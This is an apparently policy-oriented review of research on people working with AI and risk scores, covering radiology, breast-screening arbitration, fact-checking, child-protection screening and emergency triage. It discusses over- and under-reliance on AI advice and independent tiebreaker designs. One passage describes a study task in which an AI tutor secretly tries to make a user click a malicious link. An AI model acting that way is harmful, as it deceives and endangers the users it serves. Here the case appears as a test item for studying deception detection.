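Knowing how reliable one's own judgement is may be a better target for training. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the radiologists' judgements on 15 findings, most of them rare. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of difference in the match. The result was no longer clear when Martin measured the match in another common way, and it does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own reliability would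 produce the gain.

Evidence on displays is also limited. In the fact-checking experiment, the three-level prediction was always 24%, 57% or 81%. People did as well with it as with the exact probability, but the simpler display did not correct the underlying problem. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a display that broke the AI's fact-checking into visible steps. Across all its conditions, 233 participants averaged 66%, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

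In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists received an AI system's full written reasoning and a draft report. The average time to read an abnormal X-ray and submit a report fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5, and the radiologists mostly agreed that the AI had improved their decisions. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since a persuasive mistake could also make a radiologist feel more confident.

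### What testing professionals adds, and what remains open

The X-ray experiment rules out some simple explanations for why people fail to improve on an algorithm. The radiologists were skilled, about 60% had used AI tools at work, and they had information that the AI lacked. Their unaided readings agreed with the panel about as often as those of the Stanford radiologists who had originally examined the same patients, so they were probably making a normal effort.

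The experiment also suggests a limit to the first step in Green's plan, which is to test laypeople. The radiologists and the lay fact-checkers both relied too little on the AI. If their reasons differed, a remedy developed with laypeople, such as warning them about overconfidence, might not help radiologists much. An agency could find a problem with an arrangement by testing laypeople but still need to test professionals to learn how to fix it.

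The setting was still artificial. The patients had already been treated, so no decision could harm anyone or lead to a lawsuit. Radiologists reported probabilities on a slider instead of writing a report, and recommended treatment, which is usually another doctor's job. They had no earlier X-rays of the same patient for comparison. The AI system dates from 2019, and a newer one that also used the patient's history could leave radiologists with less to add. Trials in real care, such as the Swedish mammography trial, are needed to show whether patients benefit.

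A single experiment also cannot show what radiologists do after years with the same system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully.

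## Independent judgements compared with reviewed AI advice

When Agarwal and colleagues divided fact-checking between people and an AI system, nobody had to review the predictions the system was confident about. Review is also unnecessary if a person and the system judge every case separately and someone compares their answers afterwards. Berger and colleagues, whose formula for reviewed advice appeared in the worked example, propose such an arrangement and call it the hybrid confirmation tree:

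1. A person and an AI system each answer a yes/no question, and the person does not see the system's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and this person's answer is final.

Both people only make predictions, and neither has to decide how far to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues argue that this arrangement keeps humans in control, because at least one person has independently reached every final answer. The arrangement may not satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for overseers to interpret a system's output and be able to override it.

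### A reanalysis of ten datasets

Berger and colleagues simulated the arrangement using ten datasets from earlier experiments, rather than trying it with real teams. The datasets contained over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest. In each dataset, people had made some judgements without AI and others with its advice. The researchers paired up people who had judged the same case without AI, compared the first person's answer with the AI's, and used the second person's answer when the first person and the AI disagreed.

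These simulated groups were more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), but more than half of the cases came from the rearrest dataset, where the difference was 5.8 points. If each dataset counts equally, the average difference is about 3.4 points. In four of the ten datasets, the interval for the difference includes zero, so the evidence is stronger for a general advantage than for an advantage on any particular task.

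Berger and colleagues also compared the independent method with people who had received explanations from the AI. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. In three of those 11, however, people saw only highlighted words or example reviews, not the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject.

The independent method did worse in three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right about these reviews only 51% of the time, so a second person could do little more than guess. The AI was right 87% of the time. On this task, the independent method did 6.6 points better than ordinary advice, but 6.0 points worse than advice that stated the AI's accuracy. Where an AI is much better than people, telling them so may help more than asking a second person for an independent judgement.

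### How the disagreements ended

The two arrangements differed mainly in what happened after a person and the AI disagreed. People given the AI's advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person, who acted as a tiebreaker, sided with the AI much more often.

| Disagreement | Correct final answers with reviewed advice | Correct final answers with an independent tiebreaker |
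|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 80% | 47% |

On average, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. Per 100 cases, tiebreakers therefore gained about 7.8 correct answers when the AI was right and lost about 4.3 when it was wrong. The net gain of 3.5 is close to the average across datasets.

Tiebreakers were hardly better than reviewers at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. If siding with the AI counts as accepting its advice, tiebreakers accepted 71% of its correct answers and 53% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, compared with about 0.4 for reviewers. On these averages, tiebreakers and the AI were each right in about 62% of disagreements. Reviewers would therefore have done about as well, without a second person, if they had accepted the AI's advice whenever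 it disagreed with them.

These are rough calculations from averages. In four of the datasets, nobody recorded an answer before seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer the acceptance rates by comparing separate groups. They counted acceptance as zero in any case where everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, which probably understates how willing people were to accept advice.

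People were about 3 points more accurate overall when they reviewed AI advice than when they predicted alone. With advice, they were about 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong, and the AI was right 77% of the time. The reanalysis supports collecting separate predictions, but it does not show that people predict more accurately alone than when checking advice.

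### The two methods in the worked example

In the earlier example, a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time disagree in 36 cases out of 100. A tiebreaker who is also right 70% of the time, with independent errors, settles 25.2 of these correctly. Adding the 59.5 cases in which the first person and the AI were both right gives an accuracy of 84.7%.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human judgements per case |
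|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% | 1 |
| One person reviewing advice, at the measured rates | 76.6% | 1 |
| Majority of three people, the third asked only if needed | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Independent method, at the measured tiebreaker rates | 82.5% | 1.36 |
| Independent method, with all errors independent | 84.7% | 1.36 |
| AI alone | 85% | 0 |

The independent method overrides the AI only when two people have separately reached the opposite answer. In the example, this produces 7.35 correct overrides and 7.65 wrong ones per 100 cases, so the method is slightly less accurate than the AI alone. If errors are independent, the method is more accurate than the AI when the square of a person's odds of being right is greater than the AI's odds. Here each person's odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the square of that is 5.44, just below the AI's odds of 85 to 15, or 5.67. Following two people who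 agreed against the AI would improve accuracy if the AI were right less than 84.5% of the time.

In practice, people tend to find the same cases hard. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker was right only 47% of the time, so the measured rates give 82.5% in the example rather than 84.7%.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem in six datasets, including skin cancer, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. In five of them, people's answers resembled each other more than they resembled the AI's, beyond what their accuracy would explain. The AI alone was more accurate than the independent method in all six, even on rearrest, where it was only slightly better than people. An agency that cares only about average accuracy would have had no reason to involve people in these tasks.

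The independent method also catches fewer of the AI's errors. The AI in the example makes 15 errors per 100 cases. Reviewers who reject 80% of wrong opposing advice correct 8.4 of them. Independent tiebreakers correct 7.35, or 4.9 at the measured tiebreaker rate. Across the ten datasets, the independent method was 10.4 points more accurate than reviewed advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the independent method's advantage disappears if letting an AI error through does about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. An agency that involves people mainly to catch rare but serious errors might therefore prefer reviewed advice.

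### Independence or an extra person

The independent method needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas reviewed advice never needed one, so the reanalysis cannot separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of asking someone else. When correct advice contradicts a reviewer's first answer, the reviewer has already made a mistake, while the tiebreaker has not and may find the case easier. Researchers could separate the two effects by using two people in both arrangements and letting the second person see the AI's answer in only one.

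In the six datasets of *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the independent method was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also outperformed groups of 15 people, so using more people without an AI would not have produced the same results.

The results also depend on who the tiebreaker is. In five of the ten datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could sort them by their unaided accuracy. If the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, the least accurate people did 17 points better under the independent method than with advice. If the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, the independent method did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice for people at every level of accuracy. The researchers suggest saving the best experts for disagreements.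 However, they sorted people using the same judgements they then used in the simulation, so luck probably exaggerates the benefit of a good tiebreaker.

Breast screening in England gives some evidence on independent judgement when the number of readers stays the same. Two specialists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared results for 1.1 million women according to whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time when that decision was hidden and 33.0% when it was visible. Overall, 3.96% of women were recalled when the first reader's decision was hidden, compared with 4.16% when it was visible, and there was no clear difference in the number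 of cancers found.

Part of this difference probably comes from differences between the screening centres. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked independently, although hiding their decisions from the second reader could not have affected how they read the scans. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in recalls among six centres that used both arrangements. They also cite a Dutch study of a programme without a tiebreaker, in which independent second readings raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83% but also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

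Adding an independent reader can also help. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The benefit of Berger's method probably comes from both the extra opinion and its independence, since a second opinion is worth more if the first has not influenced it.

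### Tiebreakers who see the AI's answer

In practice, people who settle disagreements often see the judgements in dispute. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system for 45,602 past screenings in London. Working in pairs, 22 specialists then settled the cases that needed arbitration. They could see the areas the AI had marked, so they were reviewing its advice.

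The specialists overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. Of these women, 80 had cancers that doctors found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. The specialists also removed many false alarms. Before arbitration, neither reader recommended recalling 88.2% of the women without cancer, and after arbitration 96.8% were not recalled. The final results were about as accurate as those of two human readers.

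Some of the missed cancers were hard to confirm from what the AI supplied. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of those 84. A specialist who examined the marked area and found nothing suspicious had good reason to reject the recommendation, even though the woman had cancer.

Using the AI halved the number of initial human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar trade-off, with 60% more arbitration readings but 32% less reading time overall. The extra person in Berger's method may therefore add little work where two people already judge every case, but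 a bail court with one judge would need to find a second.

Radiologists may also treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings made by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading. The radiologists may have scrutinised the AI more closely, but its errors may also have been easier to recognise, since many were false alarms over features such as harmless calcium deposits. Final accuracy was still lower after AI readings (80.8%) than after radiologists' readings (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

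### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

An agency without a second person could still collect independent judgements and then show the algorithm's advice selectively. Noti and Chen tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) with 1,096 online participants, using the same defendants and risk model as Green and Chen's bail experiment. Everyone with access to advice predicted first. In one group, participants then saw the risk score only if a second model estimated that it was probably closer to the truth than their own answer.

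The table uses the same version of the Brier score as before, so higher is better. "Adopted exactly" is how often participants changed a different first answer to match the risk score they saw.

| Advice after the first prediction | Brier score | Adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
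| Only when it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. People who received selective advice came close to that level but did not exceed it. Participants adopted the score much more often when they saw it less often, even when it was shown at random. Noti and Chen suggest that people get used to constant advice and pay less attention to it. Greater acceptance alone did not improve accuracy, since people who saw the score at random did worse than people who always saw it.

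No real system could produce the last row, because it requires knowing in advance what each defendant will do, but the row shows how much there was to gain from choosing the right cases. The second model, trained on earlier participants' predictions and the outcomes, chose correctly 74% of the time. It did part of the work of telling cases apart that reviewed advice leaves to people.

### What 106 experiments found

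Most research on people and AI has tested reviewed advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The table gives differences in performance as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that experiments with different measures can be compared.

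| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, people were more accurate with AI than without it, but an agency would have done better to use either people or AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The results varied widely. Comparing people using AI with the better of the two alone, g was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose between set options and +0.19 for tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, though the interval for the second figure includes zero.

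Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

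People's habit of keeping their own answer may explain part of the pattern. In the worked example, people who respond to advice at the measured rates finish 8.4 points below the AI alone. If the two accuracies are swapped, so that the person is the better predictor, the same rates give 83.5%, only 1.5 points below the person alone. The habit lowers accuracy much less when the person's own answer is usually the better one. But it still doesn't produce a gain, so people in experiments like the one with birds must also have been better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

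Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no clear difference on average. But the analysis grouped all kinds of explanation together, so explanations that let people confirm an answer, as in the maze experiments, could still help.

### A test with a language model across many tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 online participants with the language model GPT-5-mini. The questions covered science, facts, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On 952 test questions, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between the human and model answers by comparing their confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

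The researchers then looked at 122 questions on which the model was least confident. New participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

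Berger and colleagues measured much lower rates, 34% and 20%, but only among people who had disagreed with the AI. Xu and colleagues' participants did not record an answer first, so their rates also include people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. The two studies therefore do not show that people accept advice more readily from a language model than from other AI systems.

Xu and colleagues interpret the 61% as overreliance, but the suggestions did no measurable harm on questions the model got wrong. Participants who saw them were right on 24.6% of these questions, compared with 19.3% for those who did not, a difference that could be chance. Most people would have been wrong without the suggestions too. On questions the model got right, the suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% by giving people correct answers they didn't have, though they did little to help people notice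 the model's mistakes.

The participants were not experts, and they could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. So even the answers they gave without the two suggestions were not fully independent of AI.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model break each question into smaller ones and pass the low-confidence ones to a person. This helped with some factual questions that required several separate searches, but not with detecting deception. None of the 17 deception questions ended with a correct majority answer, whereas the majority was right on nine when people judged the whole conversations themselves. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a user click a malicious link. The model broke the task into ten questions about gardening, the supposed subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

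## Child-protection and college staff who overrode a score

The best evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A call worker decides whether to screen each report in, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out. The worker has the caller's account and can look up county records on everyone involved, such as earlier child-protection cases and criminal history. These records contain hundreds of items, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into a score from 1 to 20.

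The tool contains two statistical models. One estimates how likely the authorities are to place the child outside the home, and the other estimates how likely someone is to report the child again. Staff see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

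### What staff did when the score was wrong

After the launch, a software fault gave the models some wrong inputs. For instance, database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's history. Most of the scores workers saw were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what each score should have been and compared it with what staff decided on 11,802 reports. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families with open investigations, because staff had no choice about those.

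Staff screened in 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it mislabelled because of the fault. The 66% includes the mislabelled reports, so the rate for correctly labelled reports must have been somewhat higher.

The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Investigators' findings supported these choices. Among the reports in this range that staff screened in, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and 15% of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to decisions outside the top range.

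Staff achieved this while taking the tool into account. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

However, staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A worker who reads the family's records, forms a view and gives the score only some weight will depart from it more often when it is wrong. The fault had not affected the records, so staff could still see the correct history. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

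This kind of error is also easier to catch than a mistaken forecast, because it lies in the inputs, which staff can check. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have produced with the correct inputs, so the comparison does not show whether staff recognised children whom the model would have misjudged even with those inputs.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a later version of the paper, call these departures from mistaken scores "corrective overrides". Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny staff did the same, a mistaken score of 12 would have had little influence on them, which may have made it easier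 to override.

### Racial disparities with the Allegheny tool

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of letting the score decide, under which the county would have investigated every child the tool rated as high risk.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
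|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the algorithm's racial disparity. The gap was smaller than it would have been if the score alone had decided whom to investigate, but the gap in actual decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced. Using the score alone would also have led to investigations of more Black and white children, which makes the gaps harder to compare. The ratios still show a smaller disparity with staff involved. Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the score alone, compared with 1.16 times under staff who used it.

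Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), two of whom helped develop the tool, compared changes over time across groups of cases. Their draft paper, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reports that the tool reduced disparities in screening, opening cases and removing children from their homes.

It is unclear whether staff made decisions more accurate by overriding the score. In the original analysis by Stapleton's group, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff using the score were right for 46.5%. After the county supplied better data, the order reversed, with the score right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. The researchers no longer conclude that either is more accurate. They also object to judging accuracy by whether decisions match the outcomes the tool tries to predict, because staff have other reasons to investigate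 a family and an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided part of this problem by measuring children's health with hospital records. They ran a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five child-protection workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly chose the households for which the team could see a risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

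The score, again from 1 to 20, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It is based mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and leaves out the new allegation. Teams heard the allegation first, then looked up the score and discussed the case until they agreed. They did not have to use the score, but wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

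Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). The 95% interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the index that combines them. The trial is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the score protected children.

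Teams with the score investigated different families, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. The children whom teams with the score screened out also came to less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations on the index, although this result was less certain. Because chance had made the two groups of families alike, these differences suggest that teams with the score were better at picking out the children in danger.

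Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and so left workers free to think about the current allegation. Mentions of siblings or custody in teams' notes became 4 percentage points more common, as did words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's past.

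The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it shows what the score added to human judgement. It shows less clearly whether staff improved on the score, because the law did not allow a group in which decisions followed the score alone. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by assuming that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed that children outside that 30% whom staff had investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. This assumption favours the algorithm, but teams with the score still did slightly better than the simulated group across all realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, though the difference could easily be chance.

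The closest thing to a test of overrides is a comparison of children with a score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate. When teams had not seen the score, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had seen it, later harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference), so those teams seem to have had good reasons for not investigating. But they did not necessarily disagree with the prediction. The tool made no recommendation, and a team could accept that a family was at high risk of a removal yet see no use in another visit, perhaps because an investigator had been there recently.

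### How to test past decisions for extra information

An agency that has not yet adopted an algorithm has no overrides to study, but it has records of what its staff decided and what happened next. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses such records to test whether people know something that an algorithm's inputs leave out.

Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency room with internal bleeding, and every fact the algorithm uses is the same for both, so it must give them the same score. If the doctor admits one and sends the other home, the doctor is either using other information or deciding arbitrarily. To find out which, the researchers swap the two decisions and count the errors again.

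| Patient the doctor admitted | Patient the doctor sent home | Effect of swapping the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Needed hospital care | Did not need it | Two more errors |
| Did not need it | Needed hospital care | Two fewer errors |
| Same need as the other patient | Same need as the other patient | No change |

A swap also changes nothing if the doctor made the same decision about both patients. In the remaining pairs, a doctor with no extra information would be right as often as wrong. If swapping usually adds errors, the doctor's decisions contain information that no algorithm could extract from those inputs.

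Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The algorithm, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for facts such as pulse, blood pressure and blood test results. They counted a patient as needing hospital care if the patient required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 42 swaps added errors and 2 removed them. If each of those 44 swaps had been equally likely to add or remove errors, a split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur about once in 18 billion tries.

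The information may include whether the patient takes blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include this, but a doctor can ask about it. A new algorithm could include it, so the result does not mean that only a human could have this information.

### Having information and using it well

A simple rule of admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases, compared with 55% for the same doctors. The rule would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%, and sent home 33% of those who did not, compared with the doctors' 24%.

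These results do not conflict. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, so most of their errors were unnecessary admissions. A general tendency to admit does not count against them in the swap test, which measures only whether they could tell apart patients who looked the same to the algorithm. People can therefore pass the test and still make an algorithm's decisions worse by overriding it too often.

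Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extended the method from identical cases to groups of cases that no algorithm in a set can tell apart. They used 500 chest X-rays that radiologists and eight algorithms had checked for a collapsed lung, and took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer. All eight algorithms detected a collapse in 148 of the X-rays. The published rates imply that they were right in 106 of these and wrong in 42. The table, calculated from the same rates, shows what would have happened if each of three radiologists had decided these cases instead.

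| | False alarms corrected | Real cases missed | Right out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

All three radiologists rejected false alarms at a higher rate than real cases, so they had information that the algorithms lacked. But real cases outnumbered false alarms by 2.5 to 1, so a radiologist had to reject false alarms at more than 2.5 times the rate of real cases for most of the rejections to be correct. Two of them barely managed this, and the third fell well short. A hospital might gain more by statistically combining the radiologists' judgements with the algorithms', as Agarwal and colleagues did.

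### Advice that changes the outcome

The swap test assumes that a decision does not affect the outcome it is meant to predict. This is reasonable for reading an X-ray, since a radiologist's opinion doesn't change whether the lung has collapsed. But child-protection workers and college advisers act to change the outcome.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University. The university had taken part in a randomized trial of an advising programme that combined alerts from a risk algorithm, regular reviews of students' degree plans and smaller adviser caseloads. The programme as a whole raised the graduation rate by 7% after six years, but this result does not show how much the advisers' own judgement contributed.

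The advisers had recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took at each meeting, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues matched students with similar backgrounds and swapped the actions between them. For five kinds of action, the advisers' choices predicted students' grades or next-term enrolment better than chance. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, and the researchers describe them as "potentially" expert.

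They chose the word because the test cannot establish more than that. They define an action as expertly targeted if it helps the student, if the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm did not have, and if it works better for this student because of that information. They prove that records of students' characteristics, advisers' actions and later results can never establish all three. The proof describes two situations that would produce identical records, although advisers target their actions expertly in only one.

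Students to whom advisers recommended a timetable were more likely to enrol for the next term, but the advisers' notes show that some had asked for one because they already planned to return. Three of the five actions predicted worse results. One was telling a student to make an appointment, and 109 of the 166 reasons advisers gave for doing so were about low engagement, such as missing an earlier meeting. The advisers were probably directing help to students in trouble, but the numbers alone cannot rule out that the advice did harm.

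Other notes show advisers using facts that no database held. One adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together because the student's health made walking difficult. However, the researchers matched students mostly on what the university knew about them when they first enrolled. An adviser who only reacted to last term's grades could therefore have passed the test, even though an algorithm could use those grades too.

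### What records can show before adoption

An agency that has measured an algorithm's standalone accuracy can also apply the swap test to its staff's past decisions. If staff pass, they have information worth keeping, and the agency should find out what it is. It might add the information to the algorithm or deliberately leave it to staff. Grimon and Mills suspect that leaving the current allegation out of the Colorado score helped, because workers knew exactly what they could contribute.

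Staff may fail the test only because the agency has too few cases. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs of emergency patients, six swaps changed the number of errors. Five were evidence against the doctors' decisions being arbitrary and one was evidence for it, a split that could have been chance. They needed 250 pairs for a clear result. Outcomes may also be missing because of the decisions, since nobody knows what would have happened to a child if an investigator had not visited.

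The larger problem is that old records show how staff judged cases without a score, and the agency wants to know how they will judge cases with one. Once a score is on the screen, staff may stop looking for the facts that made their judgement valuable, or they may look for them more carefully. In Allegheny County, decisions moved towards the score, and in Colorado, teams began to discuss different aspects of the family. An agency could not have found either change in decisions that staff made before they had a score. To measure such changes, it has to show the score in some cases and withhold it in others, as the Colorado county did.

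## Nurses, doctors and teaching experts tested with wrong AI output

If a score is usually right, an agency that shows it in some cases and withholds it in others will see few of the score's mistakes. Researchers can study more mistakes by taking past cases with known answers and showing participants correct AI output for some, wrong output for others and none for the rest. The wrong output may be a planted error, which the researchers insert themselves, or a mistake the system actually made.

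The cases with correct output show whether people can tell correct output from wrong output or just reject a lot of advice. The cases without AI show whether wrong advice misled people or only failed to help them.

### How an average can hide rare errors

Suppose that nurses working alone judge 80% of patients correctly, and that a new tool is right about 95% of patients. With the tool, the nurses are right about 98% of patients when the tool is right and 40% when it is wrong. These invented figures give the following results per 100 patients:

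| | Patients | Nurses' errors without the tool | Nurses' errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 95 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Tool wrong | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 4.9 |

The nurses' accuracy rises from 80% to 95.1%, slightly above the tool's own. But for the five patients the tool misjudges, the nurses make three times as many errors as before. The tool prevents 17.1 errors and adds 2, so it would do more harm than good if each added error were over 8.5 times as harmful as each prevented one. This could happen if, for example, the tool mostly fails on patients who are slowly collapsing.

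An ordinary trial could miss the problem. If nurses made 200 decisions with the tool and 200 without it, each group would include about ten patients whom the tool misjudges. The nurses would make about six errors on these patients with the tool and two without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment shows the same effect in real data. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the two before it, assuming radiologists would behave the same way if only 5% of suggestions were wrong.

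| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Average if 5% of suggestions were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 77% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

The most and least experienced groups differed by 26 percentage points when the AI was wrong, though on average they would differ by only about 4.

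### Nurses with good and bad predictions

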